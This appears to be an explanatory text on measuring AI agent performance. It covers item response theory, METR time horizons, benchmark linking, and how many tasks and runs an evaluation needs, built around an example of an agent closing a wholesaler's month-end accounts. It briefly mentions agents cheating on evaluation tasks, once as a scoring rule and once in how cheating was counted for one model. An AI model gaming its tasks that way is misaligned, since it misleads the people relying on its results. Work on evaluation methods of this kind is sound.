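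For the supplier accounts, the evaluator uses the harness that the wholesaler plans to buy, because the claim is about ordinary performance. The evaluator tunes the setup on four older month ends that are not among the 24 (all numbers illustrative). The limit is 10 million tokens per run, because raising it to 40 million made no difference on those four. The agent can reach the copied files and the simulated buyer, but nothing outside the test. The evaluator reads every run that the automatic checks flag and one in ten of the others. Cheating counts as failure in the main result, because the finance manager could not sign accounts produced that way. The evaluator also reports the score with those runs excluded.

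## Turning results into a measure of ability

Once the evaluator has a pass or fail for every run, the simplest summary is the share that passed. But agents with similar pass rates can differ in ways that matter to their users.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) gave eleven agents 250 software projects with hidden security flaws to find and repair. Each agent made four attempts at each project. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 64.2%. Astra was more consistent. It passed all four attempts on 138 projects and some but not all on 44, while Claude passed all four on 132 and some but not all on 66. A user who can check each repair and try again would do better with Claude, which solved 79.2% of the projects at least once, compared with 72.8% for Astra.

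The two agents also solved partly different tasks. Claude solved 33 that Astra never did, and Astra solved 17 that Claude never did. Luck explains some of this. If two agents each have a 20% chance of passing a task on any given attempt, and each gets four attempts, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them will pass it at least once.

Pass rates are even harder to compare when agents have attempted different tasks, because passing 50% of hard tasks may take more ability than passing 60% of easy ones. Testing researchers had the same problem with students who sat different exams. They developed item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale.

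### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest of these is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher, and falls to 27% if it is one point lower. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the evaluator can put the zero anywhere on the scale.

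Suppose three agents have made many attempts at some of three month ends, with these pass rates (all numbers illustrative):

| | Ordinary month end | Similar supplier names | Disputed delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Not tried | 73% | 27% |
| Agent B | 73% | 50% | Not tried |
| Agent C | Not tried | 27% | Not tried |

Agent B has the highest average, 62%, compared with 50% for Agent A. But B never tried the disputed delivery, and A never tried the ordinary month end.

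To separate ability from difficulty, the evaluator can set B's ability to 0. B passes the month end with similar supplier names half the time, so that task's difficulty is also 0. B passes the ordinary month end 73% of the time, which puts its difficulty at −1. Pass rates on the task with similar names put A's ability at 1 and C's at −1. A passes the disputed delivery 27% of the time, so its difficulty is one point above A's ability, or 2.

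The model can now predict the missing results. A would pass the ordinary month end 88% of the time, and B would pass the disputed delivery 12% of the time. C would pass the ordinary month end 50% of the time and the disputed delivery 5% of the time. Averaged over all three month ends, A would pass 63%, B 45% and C 27%, so A is the strongest agent after all. The comparison works only because all three agents tried the month end with similar names. If no shared tasks linked A and B, either directly or through other agents, nobody could tell whether A was better or had easier tasks.

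This example has exactly enough results to determine every value. A real evaluation has many more, and no set of values fits them perfectly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely. If an agent passes every task, the search would raise its estimated ability without limit. Statisticians prevent this with regularisation, a mild penalty for extreme values.

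The two-parameter model adds discrimination, which is how strongly success on a task depends on ability:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

With a discrimination of 2, an agent one point above the task's difficulty passes 88% of the time and an agent one point below passes 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.2, they pass 55% and 45% of the time, so the task barely distinguishes them. The grader on such a task may be giving nearly random verdicts. If stronger agents do worse on a task than weaker ones, the evaluator should check whether the answer key is wrong.

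Both models assume that a single ability describes each agent, so an agent with more ability has a better chance on every task. In CWE-bench, however, the leading agent changes with the type of security flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each lead in three of the ten types, and other agents lead or tie in the rest. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each type has only 17 to 40 tasks, but a model with a single ability can't represent any that are real.

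### Replacing difficulty with human time

A finance manager wouldn't know what an ability of 1 means. METR uses the same mathematics but expresses ability as a length of time, called the time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues start from the two-parameter model and make three changes. They don't estimate a task's difficulty from the agents' results, but use the logarithm of the time that people need for it. Ability then becomes the logarithm of a time as well, namely the length of task at which the agent has a 50% chance. Finally, each agent has its own slope, in place of a separate discrimination for each task. With time measured in doublings, the formula is:

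chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × log₂(horizon / task length)))

An agent might have a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 90-minute task is about 1.4 doublings shorter than that horizon. Multiplying 1.4 by 0.6 gives about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance of success.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds four times for every failure. At that length, the slope times the number of doublings between the 80% and 50% horizons equals the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and halving four hours 2.3 times gives about 48 minutes. That is a fifth of the 50% horizon, consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

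One advantage of this method is that METR can calculate each agent's horizon separately. In ordinary item response theory, a new agent's results can change the estimated difficulty of the tasks, and therefore the estimated ability of every other agent.

The disadvantage is that length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.7 between their success rates. After they allowed for length, a correlation of 0.38 remained, so some tasks are harder or easier for most models than their length suggests. Sometimes length doesn't predict difficulty at all. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, gave the example of SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but it didn't correlate with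 a model's success rate. He said he still didn't know why.

A model can therefore succeed consistently on some tasks about as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it originally estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could give GPT-5 only those.

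The horizon also depends on how METR turns partial scores into passes. When Kwa and colleagues used the partial scores directly, instead of the usual threshold based on human performance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from just under an hour to nearly two hours. They consider the higher figure an overestimate, because getting half the points is usually easier than matching a person half the time.

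*How to game the METR plot*, a post critical of these measurements, suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond the average score. This is largely true for ranking agents that have attempted the same tasks, since an agent that passes more of them will usually have a longer horizon. But the horizon adds a unit that people understand and makes it possible to compare GPT-2, which could do only tasks lasting seconds, with models that can work through tasks lasting hours.

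### Does every hour of work carry the same risk?

METR's formula describes how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but not why. One explanation is that a long task has many steps and the agent can fail at any of them, just as it can miss any item on a long rubric.

If each additional minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, success rates should fall like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

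chance of success = 0.5^(task length / horizon)

Under this constant-hazard model, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times as long, or 77 minutes for an agent with a four-hour 50% horizon.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has withdrawn this model, which he had proposed in 2025. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve from survival analysis, in which the risk can rise or fall as the task gets longer:

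chance of success = 0.5^((task length / horizon)^K)

The risk is constant if *K* is 1 and falls if *K* is less than 1. Ord now accepts that the risk probably falls. Agents therefore do better than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

The table compares the three curves for an agent with a four-hour horizon. METR's curve has a slope of 0.6. The last column uses *K* = 0.7, chosen here to give about the same 80% horizon as METR's curve.

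| Task length | METR's curve | Constant risk | Falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| 90 minutes | 70% | 77% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 25% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% | 16% |

METR's curve and the falling-risk curve are almost identical on tasks of up to four hours. They differ noticeably only on much longer tasks, where METR has the least data, so the choice between them matters most for estimating how often an agent will succeed on tasks far longer than its 50% horizon.

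The risk of failure can fall as tasks get longer even if the agent doesn't become more reliable the longer it works. Suppose the risk is constant on every task, but the agent's half-life is 20 hours on half of the tasks and two hours on the other half. As task length rises from zero to two hours, the average success rate falls by 28%. Between 20 and 22 hours, it falls from 25% to 23%, a relative drop of only about 7%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on tasks with the 20-hour half-life. This explanation is plausible for GPT-5, which always passes some tasks and always fails others.

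### Where the scale gives out

METR can measure a horizon accurately only if it has enough tasks of about that length. In 2025, the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 of METR's tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot*. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the horizons of several models. The table gives the estimates in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

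| Model | Original tasks | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new estimates are mostly within the old confidence intervals, but they are lower for older models and higher for newer ones. This shortened the apparent doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the change reflects the choice of tasks as well as the models' abilities.

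Even the larger collection soon became too easy, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when Claude Mythos Preview joined its chart. If an agent passes almost every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half. Small decisions can then change the result enormously, as the choice of how to count cheating did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The much longer tasks in METR's November 2026 capability report are meant to help with this.

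The calculation can also contain mistakes. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularisation. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The values in the table predate it. For Claude Opus 4.5, a 20% reduction would be about an hour, which is small compared with its confidence interval of about three to twelve hours.

Horizons at other success rates are less reliable, because METR's curve has only two parameters and can't fit short and long tasks separately. Suppose a new version of the four-hour agent gets better at long tasks but stays the same on short ones. The best-fitting curve might then have a 50% horizon of six hours and a slope of 0.45, which would lower the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to 43 even though the agent hasn't become worse at anything. METR acknowledged the problem in a January 2026 post and said a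 more flexible curve would be better, but that it has too few tasks to fit one.

The post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* criticises the 80% horizons for a related reason and proposes a "marginal" calculation, which averages over the differences between tasks of the same length rather than describing a typical one. A statistician who does some work for METR agreed in the comments and had used the same approach in a separate version of the model.

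An employer might prefer a 99% horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the agent almost never fails. A METR author estimates that measuring it would require about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Finally, a horizon applies only to the kind of work on which METR measured it, mostly software and research. Using the same method, METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models were poor at interpreting what they saw. If those ratios held for an agent with a four-hour horizon in software, its horizon for on-screen work would be about two to six minutes. The wholesaler therefore can't infer from an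 agent's software horizon that the agent could reconcile the supplier accounts.

### Joining benchmarks together

Timing people on every new benchmark is expensive. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tries to use AI models' results alone to estimate how long tasks take people.

They combined METR's tasks with four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and GDPval, and fitted the two-parameter model to all the results at once. About half of the combinations of model and task had a result. They then compared the estimated difficulty of METR's tasks with the known human times and found a nearly straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time (R² = 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Each point of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. This line let them convert the difficulty of any other task into an estimated human time.

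The best test was on Cybench, a benchmark of computer security puzzles with recorded times for the first person or team to solve each one. Liu and colleagues' estimates were within a factor of two of these times for 92.3% of the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated the times from descriptions of the puzzles, and their estimates were usually too high. But Liu and colleagues' estimates fit the recorded times much less closely (R² = 0.45) than they did on METR's tasks. METR's tasks take from seconds to many hours, and this wide range makes it easier to get a high R².

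Liu and colleagues also estimated that the length of tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. This supports METR's trend but doesn't independently confirm it, because they calibrated their scale using METR's tasks and human completion times.

The method is also least useful for the tasks that METR most needs to time. If no model solves a task, the results show that it is beyond the models' ability, but not by how much. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their test on Cybench for this reason. Evaluators still have to time people on tasks just out of the models' reach.

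Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, also builds on item response theory. According to Liu and colleagues, the index treats a whole benchmark the way BRIDGE treats a single task. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. As in the example with the three month ends, overlaps place all the results on one scale. Epoch AI can compare an old model and a new one that share no benchmarks if models released in between were tested on both the old benchmarks and the new ones.

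The resulting score has no natural unit, although it correlates with METR's horizons. It depends on which benchmarks it includes. When Liu and colleagues wrote their paper, Epoch AI's calculation ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first. They suspect that the choice of benchmarks explains the difference. A small lead on either scale is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another at a particular job.

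### Predicting difficulty without running agents

So far, estimating a task's difficulty has required results from agents, which can be expensive to collect. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) puts the average cost of one run through SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. An evaluator who could predict difficulty from the task itself could drop tasks that are too easy before paying for any runs.

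Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks without running agents on them. They first used the Rasch model to estimate each task's difficulty from existing results. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason through each task in writing, without attempting it, and measured how uncertain other language models were about each next word of that reasoning. They used this uncertainty, along with features such as the structure of the task description, to predict the task's difficulty.

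The predicted and estimated rankings correlated at 0.399 for new tasks from familiar benchmarks and at 0.225 for tasks from benchmarks new to the method. Predictions based only on the length of the task description gave a correlation of about 0.1 in both cases. If difficulties follow a bell curve, the method would order about 64% of task pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 58% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be good enough for a rough first sorting, but not for setting the difficulty of a test.

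Krsteski and Meyer also warn that AUC, a common measure of accuracy, makes such predictions look better than they are. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still reached an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. A predictor using difficulties estimated from the actual results reached 0.937.

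Ge and colleagues score their own predictions on four programming benchmarks with AUC, but they compare their method with a baseline that already uses each agent's average success rate, so any advantage over it must come from information about the tasks. Their method beat the baseline on all four benchmarks. It uses the reference solution and tests as well as the problem description, which is realistic for benchmark designers because they have all three before any agent runs.

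They also split an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the harness:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + harness ability − difficulty)))

Adding a model's ability to a harness's ability makes it possible to predict how the model will do in a harness it hasn't been tested in. But this implies that the better of two models is better in every harness, because changing the harness changes both models' totals by the same amount. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and lost to it in another. If that reversal is real, adding the two abilities can't reproduce it, and evaluators still have to test the combination of model and harness they care about.

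Poor predictions can also help reveal problems with tasks. Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking at tasks that turn out much harder than predicted, because they may be impossible or have a faulty grader. Tasks that turn out much easier may have been in the models' training data.

For the supplier accounts, the evaluator keeps the weighted pass rate as the main result and doesn't calculate a time horizon. Each of the 24 month ends takes a person about ten hours, so the tasks don't vary enough in length to fit a curve. Much of the work is also on separate suppliers, which several people could divide among themselves, and METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. To compare the three agents, the evaluator uses the Rasch model, which leaves out discrimination, because three agents are too few to estimate it. Next year, the evaluator will keep eight of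 the month ends and replace the other 16 with new ones, so that later agents can be placed on the same scale (all numbers are illustrative).

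## How many tasks and runs are needed

In the earlier example, the agent passed 11 of 12 ordinary month ends and 6 of 12 with a costly problem, for an estimated pass rate of 81% on real month ends. It would probably have scored differently on another 24 month ends, or on a second attempt at the same 24. The wholesaler's claim requires 90%, so the evaluator needs to know whether chance alone could explain the shortfall.

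### Where the error comes from

Some of the error comes from the choice of tasks. If the companies' archives had happened to supply more disputed deliveries, the agent might have failed more often.

An agent's score can also vary between runs of the same task, because a language model's output is partly random. On one office task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third. An evaluator who ran each model only once could have ranked either one far ahead.

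Developers can turn this randomness down to zero, but runs still differ, partly because of rounding errors and the way servers process requests in batches. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two such runs of a software repair task in which the first 93 tokens were identical. The agent then searched a single file in one run and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

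Graders add error when they would give the same work different verdicts. Adding tasks won't necessarily fix this, because a model judge that prefers one agent's style will prefer it on every task. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, describes a limit on what adding test items can achieve.

Differences between harnesses, such as those in ShellBench, count as error only if the claim is about the model in general. The wholesaler's claim is about one specific harness, so the evaluator can keep the harness fixed.

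The claim also determines whether the choice of tasks counts as error. The US standards agency NIST, in its *New Report* (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The wholesaler needs generalized accuracy, because its next month end won't be one of the 24.

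### A formula for tasks and runs

Generalizability theory, which the military's researchers used on their hands-on tests, goes back to Lee Cronbach and colleagues in 1972. The evaluator tests several agents on several tasks, with repeated runs and more than one grader, then splits the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) into a part for each source and each combination of sources. The evaluator can use these parts to predict the error of a different design, such as one with fewer graders and more tasks. Shavelson (1991) explains in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* that older methods gave a separate reliability figure for each kind of error, so the user had to decide which one was right.

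Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the formula for an agent that attempts every task the same number of times:

variance of the average score = task variance / number of tasks + run variance / (number of tasks × runs per task)

Task variance is how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task. Run variance is the chance of success times the chance of failure, averaged over the tasks. Together with the number of tasks and runs, they determine the variance of the measured success rate. The square root of that variance is the standard error, and the true success rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one.

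For example, METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Suppose it has a 50% chance on each task in the last group, so its average across all the tasks is also 50%. On the other two thirds, its chance of success is 50 points away from that average, so the task variance is 2/3 × 0.5², or 0.167. Only the last group adds to the run variance, which is 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.083.

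| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 6.0 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.8 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |

Adding a task reduces the error more than adding a run. Running 50 tasks six times instead of once takes 250 extra runs and reduces the error to 6.0 points, but adding 19 tasks and running each one once would do the same. A new task usually takes much more work than a new run, since someone has to build it, check it and perhaps time people on it. But no number of runs on the same 50 tasks can bring the error below 5.8 points.

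A common mistake is to treat 300 runs on 50 tasks as 300 separate tasks, which would give a standard error of 2.9 points instead of 6.0. Milletarì and Kundu show the same problem in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, where pooling all the runs gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

For the supplier accounts, the evaluator applies the formula to each group of month ends and weights each result by that group's share of real work. With one run per task, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 95%. The agent may meet the 90% requirement or fall well short of it.

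### When more runs are worth paying for

Repeated runs are more useful when the question is about a fixed set of tasks, such as whether a new harness does better on the same benchmark. In that case, only the second part of the formula matters. In the GPT-5 example, running each task six times instead of once would reduce the standard error on those 50 tasks from 4.1 points to 1.7.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this kind of error on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two harnesses, each at two levels of randomness, and ran every combination ten times, for 60,000 task attempts in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an apparent improvement of two or three points may be due to chance.

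The scores of a typical combination had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The number of runs needed to compare two agents is then:

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference to detect)²

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

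These numbers apply only to those 500 tasks. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the formula above, the choice of tasks adds roughly another 1.5 points of error to any claim about similar repairs in general. Averaging nine runs would reduce the error from run-to-run variation to 0.5 points but leave the error from the choice of tasks unchanged. The models were open ones from 2025, and newer agents may vary more or less.

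### Average success and consistent success

In the GPT-5 example, the average pass rate is 50%. The chance of passing all three runs is 100% on the first third of the tasks, zero on the second and 12.5% on the last, which averages to 37.5%. The chance of passing at least one of the three is 62.5%. Evaluators have to calculate these chances for each task before averaging, because cubing the overall 50% would give 12.5%, which wrongly assumes a 50% chance of passing on every task.

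A user who gets one attempt per task needs to know the average success rate across runs. Success in at least one run is enough for someone who can check the result and try again. Success in every run matters when the same task keeps coming back, as when hundreds of customers ask for the same kind of refund.

The wholesaler never closes the same month twice, so it would want to know how often the agent gets three different month ends right in a row. If each month is an independent draw from tasks like those in the example, that chance is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The wholesaler could easily mistake the 37.5% for this figure.

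Estimates of consistency from a few runs can also be misleading. If an agent passes four of six runs, cubing 4/6 gives an estimated 30% chance of three successes in a row. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this estimate is biased upwards because it can count the same successful run more than once. A better estimate is the share of all possible sets of three runs in which every run succeeded, which here is 4 of 20, or 20%. Passing all six runs also doesn't prove that an agent always succeeds, since an agent with a 61% chance of success on each run would pass all six 5% of the time. GPT-5 may therefore be less reliable than it looks on some of the tasks it "always" solved in METR's six runs.

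In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, DeepSWE-preview passed all five runs on 15.5% of tasks and at least one run on 52.9%. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all five runs on only 0.5%. Devstral 2, a stronger model, averaged a 63.5% pass rate and passed all five runs on 49.1%.

Repeated runs can also show what has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model with a further-trained version on tasks from five business settings, such as retail and banking support. The further-trained version had a clearly higher average. But when each model got five or 20 attempts per task, the number of tasks they solved at least once did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The training seems mainly to have helped the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve.

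Some failures hardly depend on luck. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analyses, gave 13 agents three attempts at each task. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent managed this on 11.1% of tasks. On tasks labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts at every task it passed at least once.

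An agent can also be inconsistent in ways that success rates don't show. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. An agent that always produces a correct ledger but takes different steps every month is harder to audit.

### The same problem in tests of people

Scores in the military's hands-on tests depended far more on the tasks than on the examiners, and tests of schoolchildren show the same pattern. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied generalizability theory to five sets of practical tests, in which pupils did science experiments or mathematics problems and military personnel did parts of their jobs. Riflemen, for example, performed CPR and measured distances on a map while two examiners marked each step.

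The third column shows how much of the variation came from different people doing well on different tasks. The last column shows how many tasks would be needed for a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in average scores would reflect lasting differences between people.

| People tested | Tasks and raters | Variation from person-task combinations | Tasks for 0.80 reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
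| 50 pupils (science) | 2 tasks, 2 raters | 82% | 23 |
| 105 pupils (mathematics) | 3 tasks, 2 raters | 49% | 15 |
| 120 pupils (California science test) | 5 tasks, 3 raters | 48% | 8 |
| 26 Navy machinist's mates | 11 tasks, 2 raters | 60% | 17 |
| 150 Marine riflemen | 35 tasks, 2 raters | 55% | 35 |

Differences between raters were negligible in all five, so one trained rater would have been enough. These raters had detailed scoring rules, so the result may not apply to finance managers deciding whether to sign a set of accounts.

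Using that many tasks takes a lot of time when each one is long. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995) estimated in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* that a student might need 9 to 17 tasks of one to three hours each.

Most of these studies gave each task only once, so they couldn't tell whether a person was bad at a task or just had a bad day. Shavelson and colleagues had 26 pupils do two of the science tasks in May and again in October. Stable person-task combinations now accounted for 32% of the variation, while 59% came from pupils doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. The study was small, but it suggests that some of what looked like an effect of the tasks was instability over time. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999) returned to the problem after Cronbach and others pointed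 out that the original interpretation might be wrong.

An evaluator who runs an agent once per task has the same problem, because a single run can't show how much results vary by chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs for this reason. In the GPT-5 example, differences between tasks account for two thirds of the variance in single-run results, and chance differences between runs account for the other third. Statisticians call the share due to tasks the intraclass correlation, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it to measure how stable an agent's results are.

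### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so much of the error from the choice of tasks cancels out. For agents A and B:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large if the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. Suppose two agents each have a standard error of 6.0 points, as GPT-5 does in the example with 50 tasks and six runs. If they attempt different tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is 8.5 points. If they attempt the same tasks and their success rates correlate at 0.7, the average that Kwa and colleagues found between models, it falls to 4.7 points. To reach 4.7 points with different tasks, each agent would need to attempt more than three times as many.

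To get this benefit, the evaluator has to calculate the difference between the two agents' scores on each task and average those differences. Checking whether the agents' separate error bars overlap loses the benefit, which can be large. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison on 104 banking support tasks, the original model scored 47.9% and the trained one 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give the 14.5-point gain a standard error of about 4.5 points, but the reported standard error is 1.2.

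The standard error of 1.2 points may be too small for a claim about banking support in general. With 104 tasks, it implies that the gain had a standard deviation of only about 12 points across tasks (1.2 × √104). This seems low, given that scores rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28, and that the change was statistically significant on 46.

### Tasks that resemble each other

All the calculations so far assume that tasks are independent, but the 24 month ends come from only four wholesalers. If one of them keeps unusually tidy records, the agent may do well on all six of its month ends for the same reason. A standard approximation for groups of equal size is:

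effective number of tasks = number of tasks / (1 + (tasks per group − 1) × correlation within groups)

If results within a company correlate at 0.2 (an illustrative number), the 24 month ends provide as much information as 12 independent ones. The standard error of the agent's pass rate rises from about 7 points to about 10, and the confidence interval now runs from about 62% to 100%.

Large benchmarks can have the same weakness. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks but only four projects, so if task scores within a project had a correlation of just 0.1, the benchmark would give about as precise an estimate as 29 independent tasks.

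One way to account for groups is to treat each group as a single observation. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, the trained model's gain ranged from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in banking support and averaged 9.0 across the five settings. Combining the reported errors for each setting gives this average a standard error of about 0.5 points. Using the spread between the five settings instead gives about 1.7. The larger error suits a claim about business tasks in general, although five settings are too few to estimate it well.

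### Showing that an agent almost never fails

Confirming a high success rate takes many more tasks because failures are rare. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). An evaluator therefore needs about 300 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. If the agent fails once, the evaluator needs about 470 tasks.

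This matches the METR author's estimate that measuring a 99% time horizon takes about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths. Running 30 tasks ten times each would not be enough, because those 30 might not include the kind of task that the agent fails at in real use.

The wholesaler's 90% requirement is easier to test, but 24 month ends are still too few. Even if the month ends were independent and the agent passed all of them, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that the agent's true pass rate was above 88%. If the true rate were 95%, the evaluator would need roughly 180 month ends for an 80% chance of showing that it was above 90%.

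The evaluator therefore runs each agent three times on each of the 24 month ends (illustrative numbers), enough to estimate how much of the variation in results is luck. The main result is the average pass rate, with a confidence interval that accounts for the month ends coming from four companies. The evaluator also compares the agents task by task, and tells the wholesaler that the test can't confirm that an agent will do nine out of ten month ends well. The 16 new month ends planned for next year will come from wholesalers not yet in the test.

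## Which findings about people do not hold for models

Many of the methods in this evaluation come from research on people. Some, such as the formula for the standard error, are mathematical and work for any test-taker, but others depend on facts about people. An employer can learn something from a two-hour test about how a candidate will perform over years of work because people who do well at one task tend to do well at related ones, and because they tire, learn and make mistakes in fairly predictable ways. An evaluator who borrows these methods has to find out which of those facts also hold for models.

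### When the same score means the same thing

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the test-taker's true level of the quality being tested, g is the group they belong to, and F is the distribution of scores. The condition holds when two test-takers with the same level of the quality have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. One group can still score higher on average if it has more of the quality. A mathematics test full of long word problems breaks the condition, because pupils who are still learning the language will score lower than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics.

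To check for invariance, researchers often describe each answer with a simple equation:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

An item's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If the loadings differ clearly between two groups, the same total score means something different in each group.

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, ICML 2026) gives an example from a personality questionnaire. One item asks how far respondents agree that they are inventive. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). When GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness accounted for only about 6% of the variation, and none of the other four traits accounted for more.

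### Human exams given to models

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on the SAT, the GRE and other exams with those of human candidates, and the reports on Llama 3 and Claude 3 have similar tables. OpenAI put GPT-4 at around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez later found that this figure depended on a comparison group that included many people who had already failed the exam. He estimated that GPT-4 would be at about the 48th percentile among people who passed.

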